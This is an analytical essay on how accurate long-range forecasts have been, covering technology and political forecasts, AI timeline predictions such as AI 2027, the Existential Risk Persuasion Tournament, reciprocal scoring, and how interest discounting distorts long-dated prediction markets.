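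Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a hit rate of 40–50% on surprising predictions persuaded him that it is not. Luu wanted to know which methods to trust. He compared the futurists with people he remembered as having good records, and admitted that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, which Luu attributed to deep knowledge of the industry. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against rash ones. Such predictions are easier to get right, so a hit rate means little unless the scorer also measures difficulty.

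### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Studies of political forecasting avoid many of these problems because researchers wrote the questions in advance and collected probabilities. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is the best-known example. Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance" by five years out, although the book is often cited as proof that it had reached chance by then.

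In the book, accuracy declines only slightly as the forecast horizon lengthens. Muehlhauser reports forecasters' results at one to two years and at longer horizons, usually three to five. The gap between experts' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged about 15 percentage points at the short horizons and 16 at the long ones. Their forecasts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the short horizons and 13% at the long ones. People forecasting outside their own field did almost as well, and their calibration was slightly better at the longer horizons.

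Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead. All of them estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and the 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of 40 possible changes to national borders. Nobody could score the last of these forecasts until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

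Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The benchmark assigns every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries in which the event had happened by the date in question. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the benchmark is hard to beat.

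| Question | Horizon | Benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because rare events have more time to happen. Comparing the forecasters with the benchmark partly corrects for this. The nuclear specialists' scores were about 67% better than the benchmark at ten years and 50% better at 25. In forecasts about borders, the forecasters' advantage shrank from about 36% to 12%, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

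The specialists on nuclear weapons clearly distinguished the likely cases from the unlikely ones. They gave countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers an average 72% chance of doing so within 25 years, compared with 9% for countries that did not. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is a firmer guide than anything known about how borders change.

This is probably the best evidence of skill in forecasting 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and 15 people provided all the specialist forecasts. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a fairly calm period.

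Another problem is that a single outcome makes it hard to tell whether a forecast was wise or lucky. In 1997 the specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had.

### Early predictions about AI

Few old forecasts of AI are precise enough to score. The 1964 forecasts about weather and data storage came from a RAND Corporation study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, which used the Delphi method of repeated questionnaires. RAND developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s to address weaknesses in ordinary expert panels, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

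Gordon and Helmer's panel on automation expected a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, with a median date of 1990. The first machines to answer a wide range of such questions in ordinary English were the language models of the 2020s, about thirty years late. Fye and colleagues' rule would have allowed an error of about eight years on this 26-year forecast.

The study also forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" for the year 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast came true by the chess standard in 1997, when a computer defeated Garry Kasparov, but it failed by a standard closer to general intelligence.

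In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted on behalf of himself and his colleague Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in that time. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, but they still could not in 2026.

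Simon's predictions about chess and mathematics fit Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Both events happened, but not in the decade he predicted, so whether he gets credit depends on whether the scoring counts dates. His predictions do not represent his contemporaries' views well. They are famous because they missed their dates, and most of the researchers in Michie's 1972 survey were far more cautious.

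Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts involving computers were more accurate than most others, but the AI predictions complicate that record. Falling costs made it fairly easy to foresee that computers would become common. They were much less useful for predicting when a program would be able to play chess at the highest level or understand a written question.

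### How fast accuracy fell

Comparisons between near and distant forecasts are safest when the same people scored both by the same rule. The table lists five such comparisons. The measures differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Forecasts | Measure | Shorter horizon | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (Fye and colleagues) | Share correct | 38–39% up to 10 years | 14% beyond 10 years |
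| Kurzweil in 1999 | True compared with false | About 1 to 1 at 10 years | Almost 1 to 3 at 20 years |
| Politics, experts (Tetlock's 2005 book) | Variation predicted | 16% at 1–2 years | 13% at mostly 3–5 years |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | Improvement on benchmark | 67% at 10 years | 50% at 25 years |
| Borders, all forecasters | Improvement on benchmark | 36% at 10 years | 12% at 25 years |

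Accuracy fell in every row, but at different rates. The nuclear specialists kept most of their advantage for 25 years, while the technology forecasters' success rate fell by more than half after ten. The subject of a forecast seems to matter as much as its time horizon. These results do not support a general rule that forecasting becomes useless after five or ten years.

Comparing hit rates between studies would be misleading because the studies scored forecasts differently. Kott and Perconti's hit rate of 76% at 20 to 30 years is twice what Fye and colleagues found at one to five years, but this is not evidence that forecasts improve with distance. Fye and colleagues required roughly the right date, while Kott and Perconti gave credit for anything that existed by 2020. Even within Kott and Perconti's collection, the result rises from 76% to 81% if every forecast that was at least half right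 counts as a success, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a line of research that was still active and making progress.

How ambiguous predictions are scored also changes the results. If Arb had counted them as wrong instead of leaving them out, Asimov's share of correct predictions would have fallen from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Lenient scoring could hide a decline in accuracy at longer range, because distant forecasts are often vaguer and so easier to count as correct.

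Selection can distort estimates of forecast accuracy. Mullins's team verified only about half of the forecasts it considered specific enough to assess. If it is easier to find evidence that an event happened than that it did not, the verified forecasts will have a higher success rate than the full set. Famous failures such as Simon's have the opposite effect, making past forecasts seem less accurate.

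None of these collections measures what the forecasters failed to predict, so a forecaster could get every listed prediction right and still overlook the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study, since failing to foresee a new weapon can be as damaging as expecting one that never arrives.

The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence. Dozens of predictions about computers and communication can all come true because chips keep getting cheaper, so they partly test a single forecast about chips. A high success rate in computing shows that relying on that trend worked in the late twentieth century, but it is much weaker evidence about AI forecasts that depend on software or on the trend lasting another thirty years.

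## Whether success on near-term AI questions says anything about distant ones

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, but many people who make such forecasts also answer questions about next year. If skill at near-term questions carried over to distant ones, readers could use short-term records to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. Testing this requires asking the same people both kinds of question and waiting for the questions to resolve. Few have done so, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

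### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began the largest test of this kind in 2022. From June to October, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports 172 questions. They ranged from AI test scores within about two years to human extinction by 2100. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers plan to compare each person's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050.

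*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what others would say.

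The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who thought AI was especially dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the disagreement may reflect how people view risk in general rather than what they know about AI.

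The experts were not a representative group. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about existential risk is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### How the tournament's near-term forecasts turned out

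The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

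| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. If these had been yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score would have been about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

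Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that experts are better forecasters.

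Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than continuing the trend.

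The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried about 2100 as the others. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that near-term success can't yet identify good long-term forecasters.

The test has limits. The accuracy scores covered bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they may hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and beliefs about AI risk. Participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation harder to detect. A zero correlation shows only that accurate people disagree with one another roughly as much as everyone else does, not that they are bad at distant forecasts.

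In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. A worried participant could answer that the danger comes from AI far more capable than anything expected by 2024, so we should expect participants to agree about 2024.

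### Todd's review of eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026 with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI researchers had underestimated it somewhat less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

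| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Software tasks completed with 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
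| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast the results of both tests as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. His forecasts were higher than most panelists' but still far too low.

Of his five formal forecasts, three remained within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. His forecast that task length would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. His one possible overestimate was that leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which looked high in October but was within his range.

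Todd gives two reasons for his misses. When he made his early forecasts, he did not know whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated gains from low test scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

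The biggest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

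That forecast was about a date thirty years away, and it is one of the few distant AI forecasts that someone can already score. But reviews made before the target date will find more underestimates of progress than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often. A forecast of 2054 can turn out too late in 2026, while nobody will be able to say that it was too early until 2054. The same is true on a smaller scale of the forecasts for the end of 2026, because in October a reviewer can already identify those that were too low but not those that were too high.

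Timing cannot explain the whole pattern, because the forecast about work tasks had reached its date, as had older forecasts that were also too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which skilled forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In a follow-up contest about 2023, the forecasters underestimated progress again even though they had seen the earlier results, and AI experts did worse than the forecasters.

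### How close *AI 2027* has come

*AI 2027*, by contrast, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, graded its predictions about 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress on each measure with the scenario's. Overall, progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. An update in July raised this figure to about 75%.

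The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted.

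Small choices about how to score a forecast could change the grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. Task time horizons grew slightly faster (1.04 times the pace) than the trend their original model implied, but about a third slower (0.66 times the pace) than the line they had published, which contained a mistake.

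Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% figure to adjust the later part of the scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to November 2028. Both adjustments assume, without evidence from the grades, that the scenario is wrong by the same proportion throughout, so that two years of sales figures and test scores can be used to predict how fast AI would improve after it had automated research.

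### How its authors changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their *AI 2027* dates in both directions. They pushed the dates back during 2025, and by the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The February grading suggests one reason for caution. By then they thought AI had sped up software research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so their estimate of the speedup at the end of the year was about the level at which the scenario had begun.

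In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for an Automated Coder earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's task time horizons, and the pair shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% success, from three working years to one. This was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement of progress could have settled. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months, a third of his total revision.

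The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They expected this before the date Kokotajlo had given in April for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

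This is a serious error for a three-month forecast, and the people who made it have one of the better records in AI forecasting. If METR's estimate is too high, some of the November revision will have to be reversed.

### Should distant dates move earlier?

This record may mean that the dates forecast for distant AI milestones are too late. If forecasters keep underestimating what AI will do in the next two years, they may be assuming too low a rate of progress, and the resulting error grows the further ahead they forecast.

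When a near-term forecast turns out to be wrong, how far to revise a long-term one depends on what caused the error. Suppose forecasters in 2024 expected AI to pass a certain test in 2028 and reach human level in 2048, but it passed the test in 2026.

| Why the test came early | New date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| AI was two years further along than anyone realised | 2046 |
| AI is progressing twice as fast as expected | 2036 |
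| The test had little to do with human-level AI | 2048 |

Todd's explanation of his errors supports the middle row, since he misjudged the rate. The mathematics result also supports earlier dates, because solving famous open problems seems closer to general intelligence than answering test questions does. But the middle row requires the faster rate to last for another decade, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

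Readers should also avoid repeating corrections that forecasters have already made. The researchers Grace surveyed have already moved their median earlier, and Todd thinks he has fixed his mistakes. Someone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a well-made forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier. The AI Futures Project has at least moved its dates in both directions. An extra adjustment makes most sense for forecasts not revised since the recent surprises.

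Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to broader outcomes. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) compares the technical and social predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. He also expected a great surge of AI propaganda, but it was smaller than he feared. His predictions that chatbots would change people's political views and that the internet would split along ideological lines largely did not come true. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would bring its AI developers together by mid-2026, but they still compete.

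Nardo argues that forecasters succeeded by taking technical trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, but that no such trend shows how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate. That seems right, but most of the evidence comes from the predictions of one man, Kokotajlo. His successful technical predictions are also evidence for longer forecasts, since he made some of them nearly five years ahead.

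The economic results only partly fit this reading. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on national income or employment so far, which suggests that test scores can rise quickly while the wider economy hardly changes. But two social outcomes, AI revenue and the use of AI at work, grew faster than most people predicted. The employment forecast was also easy, because predicting no change over 18 months is usually safe.

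Both readings can be right about different forecasts. The near-term record is a good reason to distrust late dates for milestones that resemble the tests, such as the Automated Coder. It is a weaker reason to change the forecast date for machines that can do every job, including physical ones. It provides almost no evidence about how AI will affect politics or relationships in 2046.

Researchers could measure how quickly forecasting skill fades as questions become less familiar. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and calls for research into how this success declines on other kinds. Because AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, such studies could be much larger than a forecasting tournament, but researchers would still have to wait for distant questions to resolve.

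### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Intersubjective scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by comparing a forecast with other people's forecasts. The best-known version is reciprocal scoring, proposed in Karger, Monrad and colleagues' *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can resolve. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They can pay the prizes as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

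The method works if trying to find the truth is the best way to predict the other team's answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero and collect the prize without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches a question properly, they have to do the research too to match her answer.

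In an experiment in early June 2021, 1,284 people made forecasts about the end of that month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had its prize winners drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a stricter measure that also took account of how uncertain people said they were, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

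These forecasts looked less than a month ahead, on subjects where superforecasters have proven skill. Reciprocal scoring is much less reliable when the whole panel makes the same mistake. Suppose that in 2022 Bob gave AI a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Anna gave it 9%. The tournament's median superforecaster gave 2.3%, so the method would have rewarded Bob for being closer to that figure, although Anna's forecast was better.

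Anna would also have had a reason to hide her view. Suppose her penalty is the squared distance between her answer and her true belief, plus three times the squared distance between her answer and the panel's. If she believes 9% and expects the panel to say 2%, her best answer is (9 + 3 × 2)/4, or about 4%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that any evidence she has found will probably reach the other side. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. Large teams don't help, though, when everyone overlooks the same thing.

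The tournament's scores are hard to interpret. People who predicted others' views well gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This might mean that the worried participants had poor judgement, or that people assume others think as they do, which would make the majority's views easier for its own members to predict.

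### Checking that forecasts are consistent

Some forecasts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong whatever happens. For example, a person might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, even though AGI that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2040.

Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but only a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 should be willing to make a pair of bets that is certain to lose her money. She should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and to sell a similar ticket for 2040 for 20 cents. These trades leave her 10 cents poorer. If AGI arrives by 2030, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If it has not arrived by 2040, neither pays. If it arrives between the two dates, she owes another dollar, for a total loss of $1.10.

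Such errors are common enough that Karger, Monrad and colleagues removed 72 people from their experiment for giving logically impossible answers to at least two questions. A subtler check is to ask the same question in two ways. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction, answers given as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", were around a million times lower than answers given as percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament had not tested this.

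Consistency is a low standard for forecasts. If one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and another gives 40% and 80%, both are consistent, but at least one is badly wrong. A contradiction also doesn't show which forecast to correct. For example, researchers' dates for machines doing every task and for machines doing every occupation are 69 years apart, but the gap doesn't show whether the earlier date is too early or the later one too late.

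### Early signposts

A signpost is a nearer event whose likelihood should depend on who is right about the distant future. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using several signposts at once, each linked to the distant outcome but not closely to the others. They describe a set that experts chose in 2015 as early signs that AI would cause major disruption in office work by about 2040.

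The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the result is a signpost for which group to trust. Suppose a reader trusts the groups equally at first. If Bostrom says yes, the reader should give the experts nine times as much weight as the superforecasters, because they thought the event nine times as likely. If he does not, the experts' share of the weight falls only from 50% to about 48%, because both groups expected this result, which also means the signpost will probably do little to show which group is more reliable.

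Most of the tournament's signposts were worse at showing which group was right about existential risk. Avital Morris, writing with the institute's staff, reports that the groups gave similar forecasts on many short-term questions despite disagreeing strongly about that risk. If both groups give an event the same probability, its happening doesn't favour either of them. Even a yes from Bostrom would mainly be evidence about when AGI arrives, and people who agree on that date can still disagree about whether AGI will kill everyone.

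The institute has since tried to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build branching diagrams of events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The study involved 21 AI experts, along with skilled general forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast that outcome and the four nearer events that were most informative in the study. Users also estimate the chance of the catastrophe if each event does or does not happen.

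Those conditional estimates determine how much an event should change a forecast, and they are themselves long-range forecasts. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks a warning event is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If the event happens, the estimate should rise to about 31%. But if the event is equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. By the end of the decade, people will know whether many of these events have happened, but they still won't know whether the factor of four was correct.

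## Whether caution or incentives lead researchers to short forecasts

Anyone who forecasts what AI will be like in 2050 has to wait most of a career to learn whether the forecast was right. Researchers might avoid such work out of caution, because they doubt that anyone can do it well, or because of incentives, if even good long-range work brings them little money or recognition. Paying for more long-range forecasts would help if incentives are the obstacle, but if the caution is justified, it would mostly produce more bad forecasts.

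### Money locked up in prediction markets

Incentives are easiest to measure in prediction markets, where prices and trades are public. The platform usually holds a trader's stake until the question settles, when it could be earning interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in 20 years is worth 46 cents today, so a 50% chance of that dollar is worth about 23 cents.

Discounting drives traders away from long-dated contracts instead of lowering every price, because each bet needs two traders whose stakes add up to the $1 that the winner will receive. If one pays 23 cents for an even chance of winning, the other has to put up 77 cents for the same chance.

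Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out who would still trade. Let *p* be the price of a "yes" contract in dollars, *q* the trader's probability for the event, and *b* the amount $1 invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the market settles. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *pb*, and buying "no" only if 1 − *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*. Traders whose probabilities fall between these limits stay out. The table shows the limits at a price of 50 cents and 4% interest.

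| Years until the market settles | Value today of a certain $1 | Traders who stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | Those who put the chance at 48–52% |
| 5 | 82 cents | Those who put it at 39–61% |
| 10 | 68 cents | Those who put it at 26–74% |
| 20 | 46 cents | Everyone |

A dollar guaranteed to arrive more than about 18 years from now is worth less than 50 cents today. Two people certain of opposite outcomes would therefore each pay less than 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if they are right. Together they would not cover the $1 payout, so no price would produce a trade. Traders can sell early, and some might buy a contract about 2050 because they expect others to pay more for it next year, but the price would then partly be a forecast of other traders' opinions.

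Discounting also distorts the prices of the trades that do happen. Suppose "yes" costs 90 cents and the market settles in two years. A buyer has to think the chance of "yes" is above 97%, but a seller only has to think it is below 89%. Buyers are therefore likely to be scarcer than sellers, which pushes the price down towards 50 cents. Low prices are pushed up for the same reason.

Traders have little reason to correct errors in long-term prediction markets. If "no" costs 90 cents on a 20-year question and a trader thinks it is worth 95, the expected profit is 5.6% over the whole period, or about 0.3% a year. So the price can continue to imply a 10% chance even when well-informed traders think the chance is 5%.

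Page and Clemen found the expected pattern in more than 500,000 trades on 1,787 markets run by the website Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents about 87% of the time. The distortion was larger when a market had more than 100 days left. The longest market lasted 649 days, so the data cover only questions that AI forecasters would call near-term.

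Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe an extreme case from Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets. For months, a bet that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 cost about 96 cents. A trader who made this bet would have earned only about 4.2% for locking up the money for most of the year, so the price may not mean that traders saw a 4% chance of his return.

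Gebele and Matthes then studied contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week. These contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew with the time left until settlement. Correcting for discounting removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, depending on how they estimated the discount. They may have overstated the original gap, because they excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which traders could not have identified at the time.

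### Paying interest on stakes

The most direct remedy is for platforms to pay interest on open bets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. These changes were too recent for any long market to have opened and settled under them, so Maresca simulated 400 markets with language models as traders. Half the markets settled in four days and half in two years, and traders received the same amount of information in each.

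| Simulated market | Average price error | Share of wealth held in bets |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait affected how much the traders bet much more than it affected the accuracy of prices. A theoretical model had predicted an error of about six points. Since the traders knew as much about the distant event as about the near one, caution cannot explain why they bet less. Maresca acknowledges that language models may trade more rationally than people.

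Even with interest, some mistakes would not be worth correcting. At 4% interest, the trader who buys "no" at 90 cents on a 20-year question would expect to earn about 4.3% a year. A safe bond would pay 4%, and the extra 0.3 percentage points are a poor reward for the risk of losing the whole stake.

The payments have also not covered distant questions. Polymarket pays its 4% "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but in March 2026 all 13 eligible events were political, none was about AI, and the furthest away was the 2028 US presidential election.

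Platforms can also release traders' money before a market resolves. Someone who bets against two of three election candidates is certain to win at least one bet, so Polymarket lets the trader swap both bets for a dollar now and a bet on the third candidate. Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of near-certain bets stayed closer to $1 in markets with this feature. A market on the decade in which AGI will arrive could work the same way.

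Locked-up money can explain why traders avoid distant questions, but most researchers do not bet on their forecasts. Metaculus users do not stake money either, and most of the site's questions about the timing of AI events had long horizons. That fits the discounting explanation, although Metaculus may also attract people who enjoy distant questions.

### Late prizes in tournaments

Tournaments have a similar problem because organisers must wait decades to score distant forecasts. In a 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues call tournaments "misaligned" with forecasting existential risks, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow.

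The delay in paying prizes for long-term forecasts is the easiest problem to fix. At 4% interest, a $1,000 prize paid in 2050 is worth about $390 today, but an organiser who invested $1,000 now could pay out about $2,560 in 2050. A larger prize would not do much about the other problems. The winner may have died or the organisation may have closed by then, and a high score in 2050 will not help a young forecaster get a job in 2030.

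In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that long-range exercises were rarely set up as tournaments, so forecasters did not compete on the same questions. Some studies that planned to check their forecasts used scoring rules that did not reward honest probabilities. Most questions in Tetlock's best-known tournament, the Good Judgment Project, covered only the next one to six months. Rewards for long-range accuracy were therefore weak, but this evidence does not show how much more long-range forecasting better rewards would have produced.

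Reciprocal scoring avoids the delay. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that in the 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, participants paid for matching a panel of superforecasters spent as much time on the questions, and consulted as many sources, as those paid for accuracy. Rewards paid before the outcome is known can therefore encourage effort. However, the experiment's questions all resolved within a month, so it did not test whether people would work as hard on a question about 2050.

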